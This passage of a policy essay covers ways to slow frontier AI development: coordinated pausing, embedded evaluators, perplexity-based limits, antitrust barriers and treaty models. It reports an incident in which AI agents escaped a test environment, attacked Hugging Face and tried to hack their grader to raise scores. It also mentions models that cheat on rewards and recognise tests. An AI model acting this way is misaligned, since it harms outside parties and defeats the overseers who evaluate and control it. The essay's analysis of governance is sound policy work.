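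The AI Act comes fairly close to this design. The AI Office can hold a dialogue with a developer, demand documents, test the model, require safeguards, fine the company, and restrict or recall the model. SB 53 has far fewer steps. If a $1 million fine doesn't change a developer's conduct, the attorney general can only seek another one under that law. Nine days after signing the audit laws, Newsom issued an order that considered placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies and creating a government-verified "kill switch". By contrast, the Commerce Department escalated too quickly with Fable 5 in June, going almost directly from private requests to a shutdown.

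Barring a company from a market can cost it more than the largest fine. If a company with $50 billion of annual revenue earned a fifth of it in the EU, a three-month ban would cost it $2.5 billion in sales, compared with a maximum fine of $1.5 billion. The losses begin at once, rather than after years of appeals, and grow until the company complies. A ban also removes the dangerous product from the market, which matters more than compensation when the possible harm is irreversible.

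A regulator's threat to remove an established model from the European market may not be believable, because European hospitals, businesses and programmers would lose access to it. The regulator could more credibly threaten to block the developer's next model while leaving the current one available, since nobody depends on the next one yet.

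## Agreements among competing companies

Developers can also restrain one another without a regulator or a court. By mid-September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had publicly supported slower development. A shared goal may not be enough, though. In the earlier example, two companies that both prefer to be careful still go fast if each is only 60% sure the other will be careful.

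An agreement can raise that confidence. It sets a common limit, so that one company can't call a slightly smaller training run a slowdown while its rival expects no run at all. It also gives each company a way to check whether the others are keeping to the limit, and it settles what happens after a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the others may also have to notice a breach quickly.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

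In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. No company stopped, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to each company's doubt that the others would follow. Later that year, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a pause that would begin only when a test revealed a dangerous ability. It has five steps:

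1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it or similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the test it failed.

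Participating developers would also hold back related research and restrict access to similar models already on the market. They would have to keep their frontier models closed, because they can't withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who checks on the developers.

| Version | Who checks | What a developer risks by carrying on |
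|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Public criticism |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | Penalties under the contract |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every member's models | Damages for breaking its contract with the auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | Fines |

They eventually wanted a legal requirement, but thought the mutual auditor was the most promising version until then. A single auditor applies the same tests to every company and can tell the others about a failure, so competitors don't have to talk to each other.

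Contracts are a weak restraint on rich companies, because courts usually order a company that breaks one to pay damages rather than forcing it to comply. If a developer would gain $3 billion by working during an agreed three-month pause, it would still come out ahead after paying $1 billion in damages. But if the contract set damages at 10% of annual revenue, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would owe $5 billion and would do better to pause.

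The scheme also gives developers reasons to misuse it. A leading company could report a false danger to hold back its rivals, and a trailing one could do the same to catch up. Developers might also keep improving their methods on smaller models during a pause, then combine the gains in a sudden jump when it ended. To guard against false reports, Alaga and Schuett suggested open testing and whistleblower protections. They did not define which models count as "similar", although that definition determines which developers have to pause.

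### From the Hugging Face incident to a common plan

The kind of event Alaga and Schuett had in mind occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and other targets. According to Axios, the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes agents that sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar aims could take over much of the internet. OpenAI paused some of its own training, but no agreement obliged its rivals to do the same.

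About a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of several frontier developers published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. An early count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* found that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, and no one from xAI. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

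Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous, called the letter too soft. He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. The mild wording probably attracted more signatures, but it also meant companies could endorse the letter without changing what they were doing.

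On September 12, Amodei proposed a more specific plan with three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In 2023, Amodei had seen little point in a pause because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models show many of those dangers, so in Amodei's view an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

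The next day, Altman agreed that OpenAI needed no antitrust exemption or new law to begin this work, or at least saw no reason to wait for one (The Indian Express, *Should frontier AI development slow down?*). Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated an earlier suggestion that competitors review each other's models before release. Hassabis connected the plan to his own proposal for an industry standards body that would test frontier models (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Others, including the technology investor David Sacks, questioned Amodei's motives.

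The executives therefore agreed on a direction but backed three different kinds of inspector. Musk's choice is the least likely to work, because a reviewer from a rival company gains from delaying a model and from learning how it works. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which having one company scrutinize another was among the least popular safety measures. None of the replies named a limit. Two months later, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice, so its opponents and supporters were often arguing about different policies.

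### What embedded evaluators can see

Embedding evaluators is the part of the plan that has progressed most. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six employees of the non-profit METR had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move in at Anthropic") reported that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will try to share it when the need is great enough.

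Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can remove passages in narrow categories set beforehand, and METR can object publicly to a removal without revealing what was removed. These terms followed a dispute in which Anthropic and OpenAI both sought much more control over what reviewers published. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons and needs the company's approval to publish.

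Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, while six people will struggle just to read a frontier developer's internal reports (*Global Security Mag's Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Bank examiners also work for an authority that can order a bank to change, whereas METR was chosen by Anthropic and can only publish.

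A separate METR investigation shows how difficult it will be to inspect companies on their rivals' behalf. Anthropic gave the researchers unreleased test scores and let them interview staff. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that in November they estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the published version. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that revealing what drove the acceleration would give others a plan for going faster.

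McCandlish's reason is a good one, but rivals still have to rely on METR's word. Under an agreement, evaluators could reduce this problem by reporting only what competitors need to know, which is whether Anthropic has stayed within the limit. They could do this without explaining how the company trains its models, provided the limit is clear enough for a yes-or-no answer.

### Perplexity as a common limit

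OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki put forward in November 2026, proposes limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word).

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and a model gave the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is the average of the negative logarithms:

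−(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.5 + ln 0.25)/4 ≈ 1.04.

The perplexity is e^1.04 ≈ 2.83, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. A better model that assigned every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

On a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce major mathematical results. Assuming natural logarithms, the three models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects more surprising abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

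Under the proposal, developers would commit not to pass a given perplexity score until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone, such as having a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki set no first limit or date. Altman hoped the field could agree on common limits and thought that discussing perplexity would help companies develop the safety standards they had promised in the White House Accord, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

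Perplexity has a practical advantage over tests of finished models because a developer can watch it fall during training and stop before it reaches the limit, even if nobody knows what abilities a model would gain beyond that limit.

Comparing companies is harder, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte passage equally well, with a total loss of 250. A model that divides the passage into 250 tokens has an average loss of 1.0 per token, while one that divides it into 300 has an average of 0.83 and wrongly appears better. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead gives both models 0.25. Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's test set and token system, and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, according to Mowshowitz. An agreement would need a test set that every company could use but none could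 train on.

### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's figures on December 4 and published Anthropic's own. But Kaplan argued that a limit on loss is not enough, because loss measures only pre-training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well and can make it far more capable without changing its loss.

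Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal").

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
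| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also have similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

Pachocki concedes that perplexity misses gains from reasoning, but he sees later training mainly as a way to draw out abilities that pre-training has already created. If he is right, a limit on pre-training still restricts what developers can eventually achieve. But they may need years to discover everything a base model can do, and judging by o3, models can improve a lot in that time.

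Kaplan also warns that companies would find ways to improve the official score, and that a limit on pre-training alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat to get a high score. In Anthropic's recent automated tests, models with larger pre-trained bases showed less misaligned behaviour, with the score falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Some of that fall may not be real, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

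Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, and embedded evaluators. In the table above, limits of 0.89 on loss and 145 on the index would together have stopped both GPT-4.5 and o3. Each extra measure covers something the others miss, but also gives companies something else to dispute.

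Limits on computing power are easier to measure, but they miss even more. IT之家 reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, the threshold in California's law. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) instead proposes limiting the total computing power a company uses to make AI more capable. Doubtful cases would count as capability research, since a company will otherwise relabel its work as safety. The limit would still miss improvements that get more capability from the same computing power.

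The form of the limit also affects who will accept it. Suppose the companies agree to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70. A leader at 0.76 gets there first and has to wait while a company at 0.82 catches up, so the leader has more reason to refuse. If they instead agree to improve by no more than 0.02 a quarter, the follower stays three quarters behind for as long as the agreement lasts. Safety arguments alone can't settle which limit is fair, and each company will tend to be more convinced by the arguments for the one it prefers.

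### Slowing down alone

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also each took steps that did not depend on anyone else. The OpenAI entry draws on The Indian Express, and the Anthropic entries draw on Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

| Step | What the company gave up | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in training GPT-6 Astra | Slightly more than two weeks of work on its most capable model | Only OpenAI's own account |
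| Anthropic's delay of its next pre-training run | At least six weeks | Neither the original date nor the eventual start is visible from outside |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks of each new frontier model's help with capability research | Very little, since Anthropic decides what counts as exempt safety work |

In September, OpenAI was reportedly also holding back its largest planned training run while it added new guardrails. These pauses followed security failures, so they are weaker evidence that companies will slow down out of caution. A company that has just lost control of a model has strong reasons to stop and repair its defences whatever its rivals do.

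Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's delay probably cost it little. The company released Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so it was still launching the products that bring in money while it called for restraint. Its shares rose by about 7% on the day it announced the delay, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Still, the delay appears to be real, since Anthropic had mentioned it a month earlier in its stock market filing, where a false statement would have carried legal risk.

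METR estimates that if Anthropic's capabilities are advancing at twice the earlier rate and all progress stops for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year still bring as much progress as 92 weeks did before. The actual slowdown is smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits to train a new one.

Anthropic's embedded evaluators could probably confirm when the training run begins and whether staff keep to the 14-day wait. That would put little burden on the company and make both steps much more useful to a rival deciding whether to slow down. Neither company offered to continue its step if the other did the same.

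### Pledges that depend on everyone else

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow or temporarily pause development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too, Felstead reports. Tech Trenches called this a promise that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

This criticism has some force. If an agreement needs all five rivals to join, and each independently has an 80% chance of joining, the agreement has only a 33% chance of taking effect. If any four are enough, the chance rises to 74%. Requiring unanimity also lets the least willing company decide for the rest.

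A conditional pledge still has value. In the original two-company table, a company that pledges to be careful only if its rival does too gets 3 if the rival joins. If the rival refuses, it gets 2, as it would have without the pledge. A company therefore loses nothing by offering the pledge, and one that declines has to explain why. The pledge does not remove the temptation to cheat afterwards, since a company that secretly goes fast still gets 4. Anthropic insisted on verification for this reason, and it acknowledged that a credible pause would also need rules for when it starts, when it ends and who decides.

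Companies could make such pledges more useful by naming the rivals whose participation they require. If a pledge depends on every developer "near the frontier" joining, a company can argue that some distant competitor should have joined. ChinaTalk concludes that American companies could restrict their computing power or research methods without Chinese participation and probably keep a smaller lead. If so, a pledge that names only a few American developers might be enough for a moderate slowdown, though not for an indefinite pause.

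Amodei opposes stopping development altogether. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants him to say whether a pause would still be undesirable if every relevant party joined. The answer also matters to rivals, who have little reason to negotiate the terms of a conditional pause with a company that would object even if the conditions were met.

### Why antitrust law stands in the way

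American law may forbid a joint pause, the kind of agreement that would work best. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. Felstead argues that courts could treat a joint pause as one of these, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and sell products.

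A safety motive may not protect AI developers from antitrust liability if they agree to a pause. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers could argue that their products endanger people who never bought them, and a court might be more sympathetic to that. But customers who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses, so if they proved that a pause had cost them $2 billion, the companies would owe $6 billion. A promise by federal officials not to sue would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

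The features that make an agreement effective also carry the most antitrust risk. A company can slow down on its own without breaking antitrust rules, but competitors that commit to a shared limit, notify each other of progress and penalise breaches create the evidence a prosecutor would need. Alaga and Schuett advise developers not to retaliate against companies that stay out. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend, but Felstead thinks a court could still treat them as one arrangement, because a failed test at one company stops work at another.

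Even a conditional pledge carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts. The FTC alleged that Valassis had used a call with investors to offer its only rival an end to their price war. A public offer to pause if competitors do the same has a similar form, though its purpose is very different.

Existing safe harbours, meaning rules that protect certain kinds of cooperation, cover less than a pause:

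- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the merits of joint research projects, and limits damages to actual losses if the companies notify the government. Developers could use it to build a shared safety test. It generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict members' other research.
- Companies may lobby together for a law that would slow all of them, so the July letter was safe.
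- The Justice Department can say in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but its answer doesn't bind private claimants.
- The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials have mainly used it to increase supplies, and would be stretching it if they used it to hold back a product.

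Altman is therefore right that companies can start sharing test methods or admitting evaluators without an exemption. The White House Accord's meetings on standards also carry fairly little legal risk. A binding limit on development would be riskier, and Amodei has asked for government help with that.

### Would an exemption license a cartel?

One argument against an antitrust exemption is that companies can profit from slowing down together. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on training, mostly to keep up with each other, and would split the market equally at any level of spending. If they agree to halve their spending, each gains $5 billion a year while customers get worse models. They would gain just as much if their models were perfectly safe, so their support for a slowdown isn't evidence that the models are dangerous.

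Carmakers have used cooperation to limit competition on pollution controls. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American manufacturers of agreeing to hold back these controls through a joint programme meant to help develop them. The companies settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Both cases concerned the pace of technical progress, and slower progress meant the public breathed more pollution.

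An AI cartel could do more damage. The people who lose most from slower progress, such as patients waiting for a treatment, would have no say in the agreement. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The leading companies would choose how to measure danger, supply the evidence and decide when to raise the limit. A newcomer might have to accept terms written by the companies it hoped to displace. Opponents can argue that elected officials should set the limit if the danger is real, and that companies that profit from a slowdown should not impose one if officials are not persuaded.

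Antitrust law protects customers on the assumption that rivalry serves them, but supporters of an exemption can rightly answer that rivalry can also lead companies to take risks with everyone else's safety. The danger may be real even though companies would profit from a pause. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is anywhere near correct, legislation may come too late, whereas a few companies could agree on a limit in weeks.

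The answer to the argument about democracy is weaker, because an exemption would also have to pass Congress. Congress could instead require developers to stop at a specified limit, and companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution, though unlikely soon, and opposes a general exemption. The FTC's chairman, who already suspects the companies of using safety to keep out competitors, is unlikely to favour an exemption.

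A narrow exemption could answer much of the objection that such agreements create cartels. It might cover only a limit that a public body had approved, expire after a year, and prohibit any discussion of prices, customers or the release of ordinary products. Evaluators would report to that body as well as to the companies, and new developers could join on the same terms. The public body would need enough expertise to reject a limit that served the companies better than the public, because otherwise the exemption would protect a private agreement that had received very little official scrutiny.

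Until Congress acts, developers can each adopt the same published limit without promising one another anything. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as something companies could do individually. Acting individually lowers the legal risk, but it leaves each company free to drop the limit as soon as a rival gets ahead.

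## Agreements among states

Limits that American companies adopt or Congress imposes on them do not bind a developer in Beijing. The third step of Amodei's plan therefore calls for agreements between democratic and authoritarian governments. No court or police force has the power to enforce such agreements on states, so a treaty has to give each member its own reasons to join and comply.

### From the treaty to the company

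A treaty binds governments and reaches companies only through several further steps. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited each member country's production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency divided the national limit into allowances for individual producers and importers. Companies had to report what they made, and every kilogram above an allowance counted as a separate violation.

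An AI treaty would need a similar sequence of steps. Governments would agree on a limit, ratify the treaty and write the limit into national law. An agency would license large training runs, inspectors would check them, and regulators or courts would penalize breaches.

An agreement can fail at any stage between signature and national law. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998 but never ratified it, and a new treaty would normally need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. National law may also be weaker than the treaty appears to require. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States, Britain and the European Union signed in September 2024, gives each member considerable freedom in how it deals with private companies and doesn't oblige members to cover national security.

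Even a strict national law depends on the officials who apply it. In the 2010s, local governments in Hebei, an industrial province around Beijing, under-reported pollution to protect their factories until the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials in a province proud of its leading AI company would be tempted to do the same. Finally, a government can leave a treaty. Canada announced its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, when it was on course to miss its target. If a treaty must pass through five such stages and each works 90% of the time, all five work only 59% of the time.

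### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

In a self-enforcing agreement, each party prefers to comply because of how the others would respond if it didn't. The economist Scott Barrett concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that when many countries share a problem, such agreements can do little to improve on what the countries would do anyway.

A worked example of Barrett's theory from FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, has ten identical countries that suffer from the same pollution. If a country makes an effort q to reduce it, and all ten together make an effort Q, the country's payoff is

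10Q − 0.125q².

Every country benefits from the total effort but pays only for its own. A country acting alone raises its effort until one more unit costs it 10, which happens at q = 40. Treaty members also count the benefits to one another, so with k members each chooses q = 40k.

| Members | Effort by each member | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 |
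| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – |

When the treaty has two members, a third country gets 4,600 whether it joins or stays out, and the theory assumes it joins. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so it stays out. The treaty stops at three members and achieves only about 12% of the gain that all ten countries could have had.

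The members could not credibly threaten to abandon the treaty if anyone leaves. If one of ten members left, the other nine would get 16,600 each by carrying on and only 3,800 each by abandoning it. The country that left would expect them to carry on, and would get 32,600.

Countries can also agree to do less. Suppose all ten promise an effort of 60, which is 50% more than they would make alone. Each gets 5,550, and a country that left while the others carried on would get 5,600, only 50 more, so a small loss of standing would be enough to deter it. This broad, shallow treaty produces almost the same total benefit as the deep treaty with three members (55,500 against 57,200), and both are far below the possible 200,000. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), adds that cooperation is often hardest when it would do the most good, because the temptation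 to stay out is then also greatest.

Under the theory, agreements between two countries are easier to sustain. With the same numbers, each of two countries gets 600 alone and 800 under a treaty. If one leaves, the other has nobody left to cooperate with and goes back to its old level of effort, which returns both to 600. Neither has to make a threat that it would regret carrying out. Barrett (1999) calls the difference between two parties and three "huge" because, with three or more, the injured parties may prefer renegotiating to punishing.

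Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, so an agreement between those two governments could cover most of the danger for as long as frontier training stays expensive. As training gets cheaper, more countries have to join, which makes cooperation harder. However, there is no fixed number of countries at which cooperation fails. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) found that it can fail with three countries on some problems and succeed with 200 on others.

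### What good compliance shows

States keep most of the treaties they sign, but Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that these treaties often require little more than states would have done anyway. They therefore rejected some scholars' conclusion that high compliance shows penalties are unnecessary. In the ten-country example, every state would comply with a treaty requiring an effort of 40, but the treaty would not change what any of them did. Downs and colleagues found that self-interest and enforcement both mattered where states did break their promises.

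A better measure of an AI treaty's success is how much it changes what developers would otherwise have done. This is much harder to establish than how many countries have signed the treaty or even complied with it, but those counts are poor measures of its success.

### How the Montreal Protocol drew in outsiders

The Montreal Protocol is the obvious challenge to Barrett's pessimism, since it required countries to phase out useful chemicals and 163 had still ratified it by 1997. Its members made it costly to stay out by restricting trade with non-members. UNEP's *Article 4*, the section of the treaty that covers this trade, banned imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. The members also planned to ban imports of products containing CFCs, and considered banning those made using CFCs but not containing them.

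In 1990 South Korea made about half of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used. It could probably have become self-sufficient, and it expected that giving them up would be costly. But its electronics industry, which exported $13.5 billion of goods in 1989, relied on American and European customers, and South Korea joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) treats this as perhaps the most important case of trade measures leading a country to join, while noting that Korea also had other reasons, such as access to new technology.

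Trade restrictions against non-members put more pressure on countries to join a treaty as its membership grows. Suppose that joining costs a country 10 and that it loses 3 for every member that stops trading with it. It will stay out if there are three members, because it loses only 9, but join if there are four, because it would otherwise lose 12. Once it joins, the next country has more to lose by staying out. The first members are the hardest to get, so the Montreal Protocol also gave countries incentives to join. India and China made their participation depend on financial help, so the members set up a fund in 1990. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply.

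It is disputable how much of the success is due to the treaty. A 1988 American government analysis estimated that the United States would gain $1,373 billion at a cost of $21 billion even if no other country acted. FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered* concluded that the treaty may not have achieved much more than countries would have done separately. This conclusion is persuasive for the United States, but less so for Korea, India or China, which joined only after the members had added penalties and payments.

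A similar treaty on AI could forbid members to sell chips or rent computing power to non-members, or to allow non-members' models into their markets. These measures would put great pressure on a small country with a new AI industry, but less on China, which already faces American chip controls, makes some of its own chips and has turned away some that it was allowed to buy. The treaty should probably also copy an exception in the Montreal Protocol that lets members trade normally with a non-member that has shown it is following the rules. Otherwise a non-member that trained its models carefully would face the same penalty as one that did not.

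CFC makers found substitutes faster and more cheaply than they had predicted, but nobody has a substitute for a more capable AI model. Even with substitutes available, illegal trade in CFCs reached an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year, and in 1997 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to require licences for all imports and exports.

### Inspection and unequal duties under the nuclear treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gives different duties to different members. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. The rest promised never to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament.

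Nuclear inspectors can measure a specific material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and checks a country's records against its own measurements and camera footage. This method works badly for sites a government hasn't declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, and they discovered the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then introduced a stronger agreement that gives it wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

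The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to the UN Security Council, but it can't punish anyone, and each of the five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers has a veto on the Council. A member can also leave the treaty with three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Still, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials expected in the 1960s, though American security guarantees probably account for some of that restraint.

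*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024) compares three ways of governing AI with military uses. The first is a system like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with rules on how the leading states may use the technology. The second would limit development and have inspectors verify the limits in every country. The third would give one international organisation a monopoly on the most advanced AI. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, who wrote the paper, thought it too early to choose. The nuclear model has the strongest precedent, limits would address more of the risks, and a monopoly would require less intrusive inspection but cause states to lose more sovereignty.

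A frontier AI treaty modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could stop more countries from training dangerous models, in exchange for safe access to existing ones. But it would leave the United States and China free to race each other, just as the original treaty did not stop the American and Soviet arms race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also doubt that great powers would admit intrusive inspectors. They point out that inspectors can count a state's explosives without making the explosives less effective, whereas a hacking tool loses most of its value once others know about it. The Cold War provides some evidence that great powers would accept such inspections. Under a 1987 treaty on missiles, the United States stationed inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory for years, and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside one in Utah. But both countries were giving up weapons they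 could largely replace with others. When they promised in 1972 not to develop biological weapons, they agreed to no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme.

### Three proposals for AI

Since 2024, campaigners and researchers have published several detailed plans for an AI treaty. The three below differ greatly in strictness. The campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a *Conditional AI Safety Treaty* in 2025. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement later that year.

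| Proposal | What it limits | Who inspects | What follows a breach or a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | A 20-year halt to the most powerful models; no AI that improves AI; licences for other large models | National regulators, under an international treaty | Closed training runs, lost licences, prosecutions, dissolved companies |
| *Conditional AI Safety Treaty* | Training above a computing threshold needs outside audits | A network of government AI safety institutes | A pause if the institutes find the risk unacceptable |
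| MIRI's draft | No training above 10^24 operations; large groups of chips only at monitored sites | A technical body that the members set up | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force |

MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations is very low by current standards. DeepSeek used about three times as many to train its V3 model in 2024. The draft also covers any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 of them would take about five years to reach the limit, while 1,000 would take a month. People could therefore keep small groups of chips with little risk, unless better methods let developers build dangerous models with far less computing power. For this reason, the draft also restricts some research, which is much harder to police.

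*A Narrow Path* relies on politically independent national regulators. China's government is unlikely to create one, and any government might weaken its regulator if its leading company fell behind. Foreign inspectors working alongside competent national ones would be more realistic. China already lets the IAEA work with Chinese agencies at some of its civilian nuclear sites.

The conditional treaty is the easiest to sign because it stops nothing until someone finds a serious danger. Governments would then have to do the difficult bargaining during a crisis, with each asking whether the finding was a pretext to slow its companies. The institutes would also need members that both sides trust, and their international network had no Chinese member when it began in 2024.

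In Barrett's terms, MIRI's draft is a deep treaty, while the conditional treaty is shallow as long as the tests find no problem. A deep treaty needs a strong punishment, but it is hard to believe that states would carry out MIRI's final punishment against an offender with nuclear weapons. A threat to resume racing is more believable, as it is between companies, but it works only if a state discovers the breach before its rival has a decisive lead.

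### What states could check

Some checks need no cooperation from the other side. Satellites can photograph large data centres and their power lines. Training a model with 10^26 operations in a month would take about 100,000 H100s, which would use around 140 megawatts with their cooling, as much as a small city. Customs records, financial intelligence and defectors can provide some of the missing information. With permission, inspectors could visit a data centre and count its chips, or check production at the few factories that make the most advanced chips.

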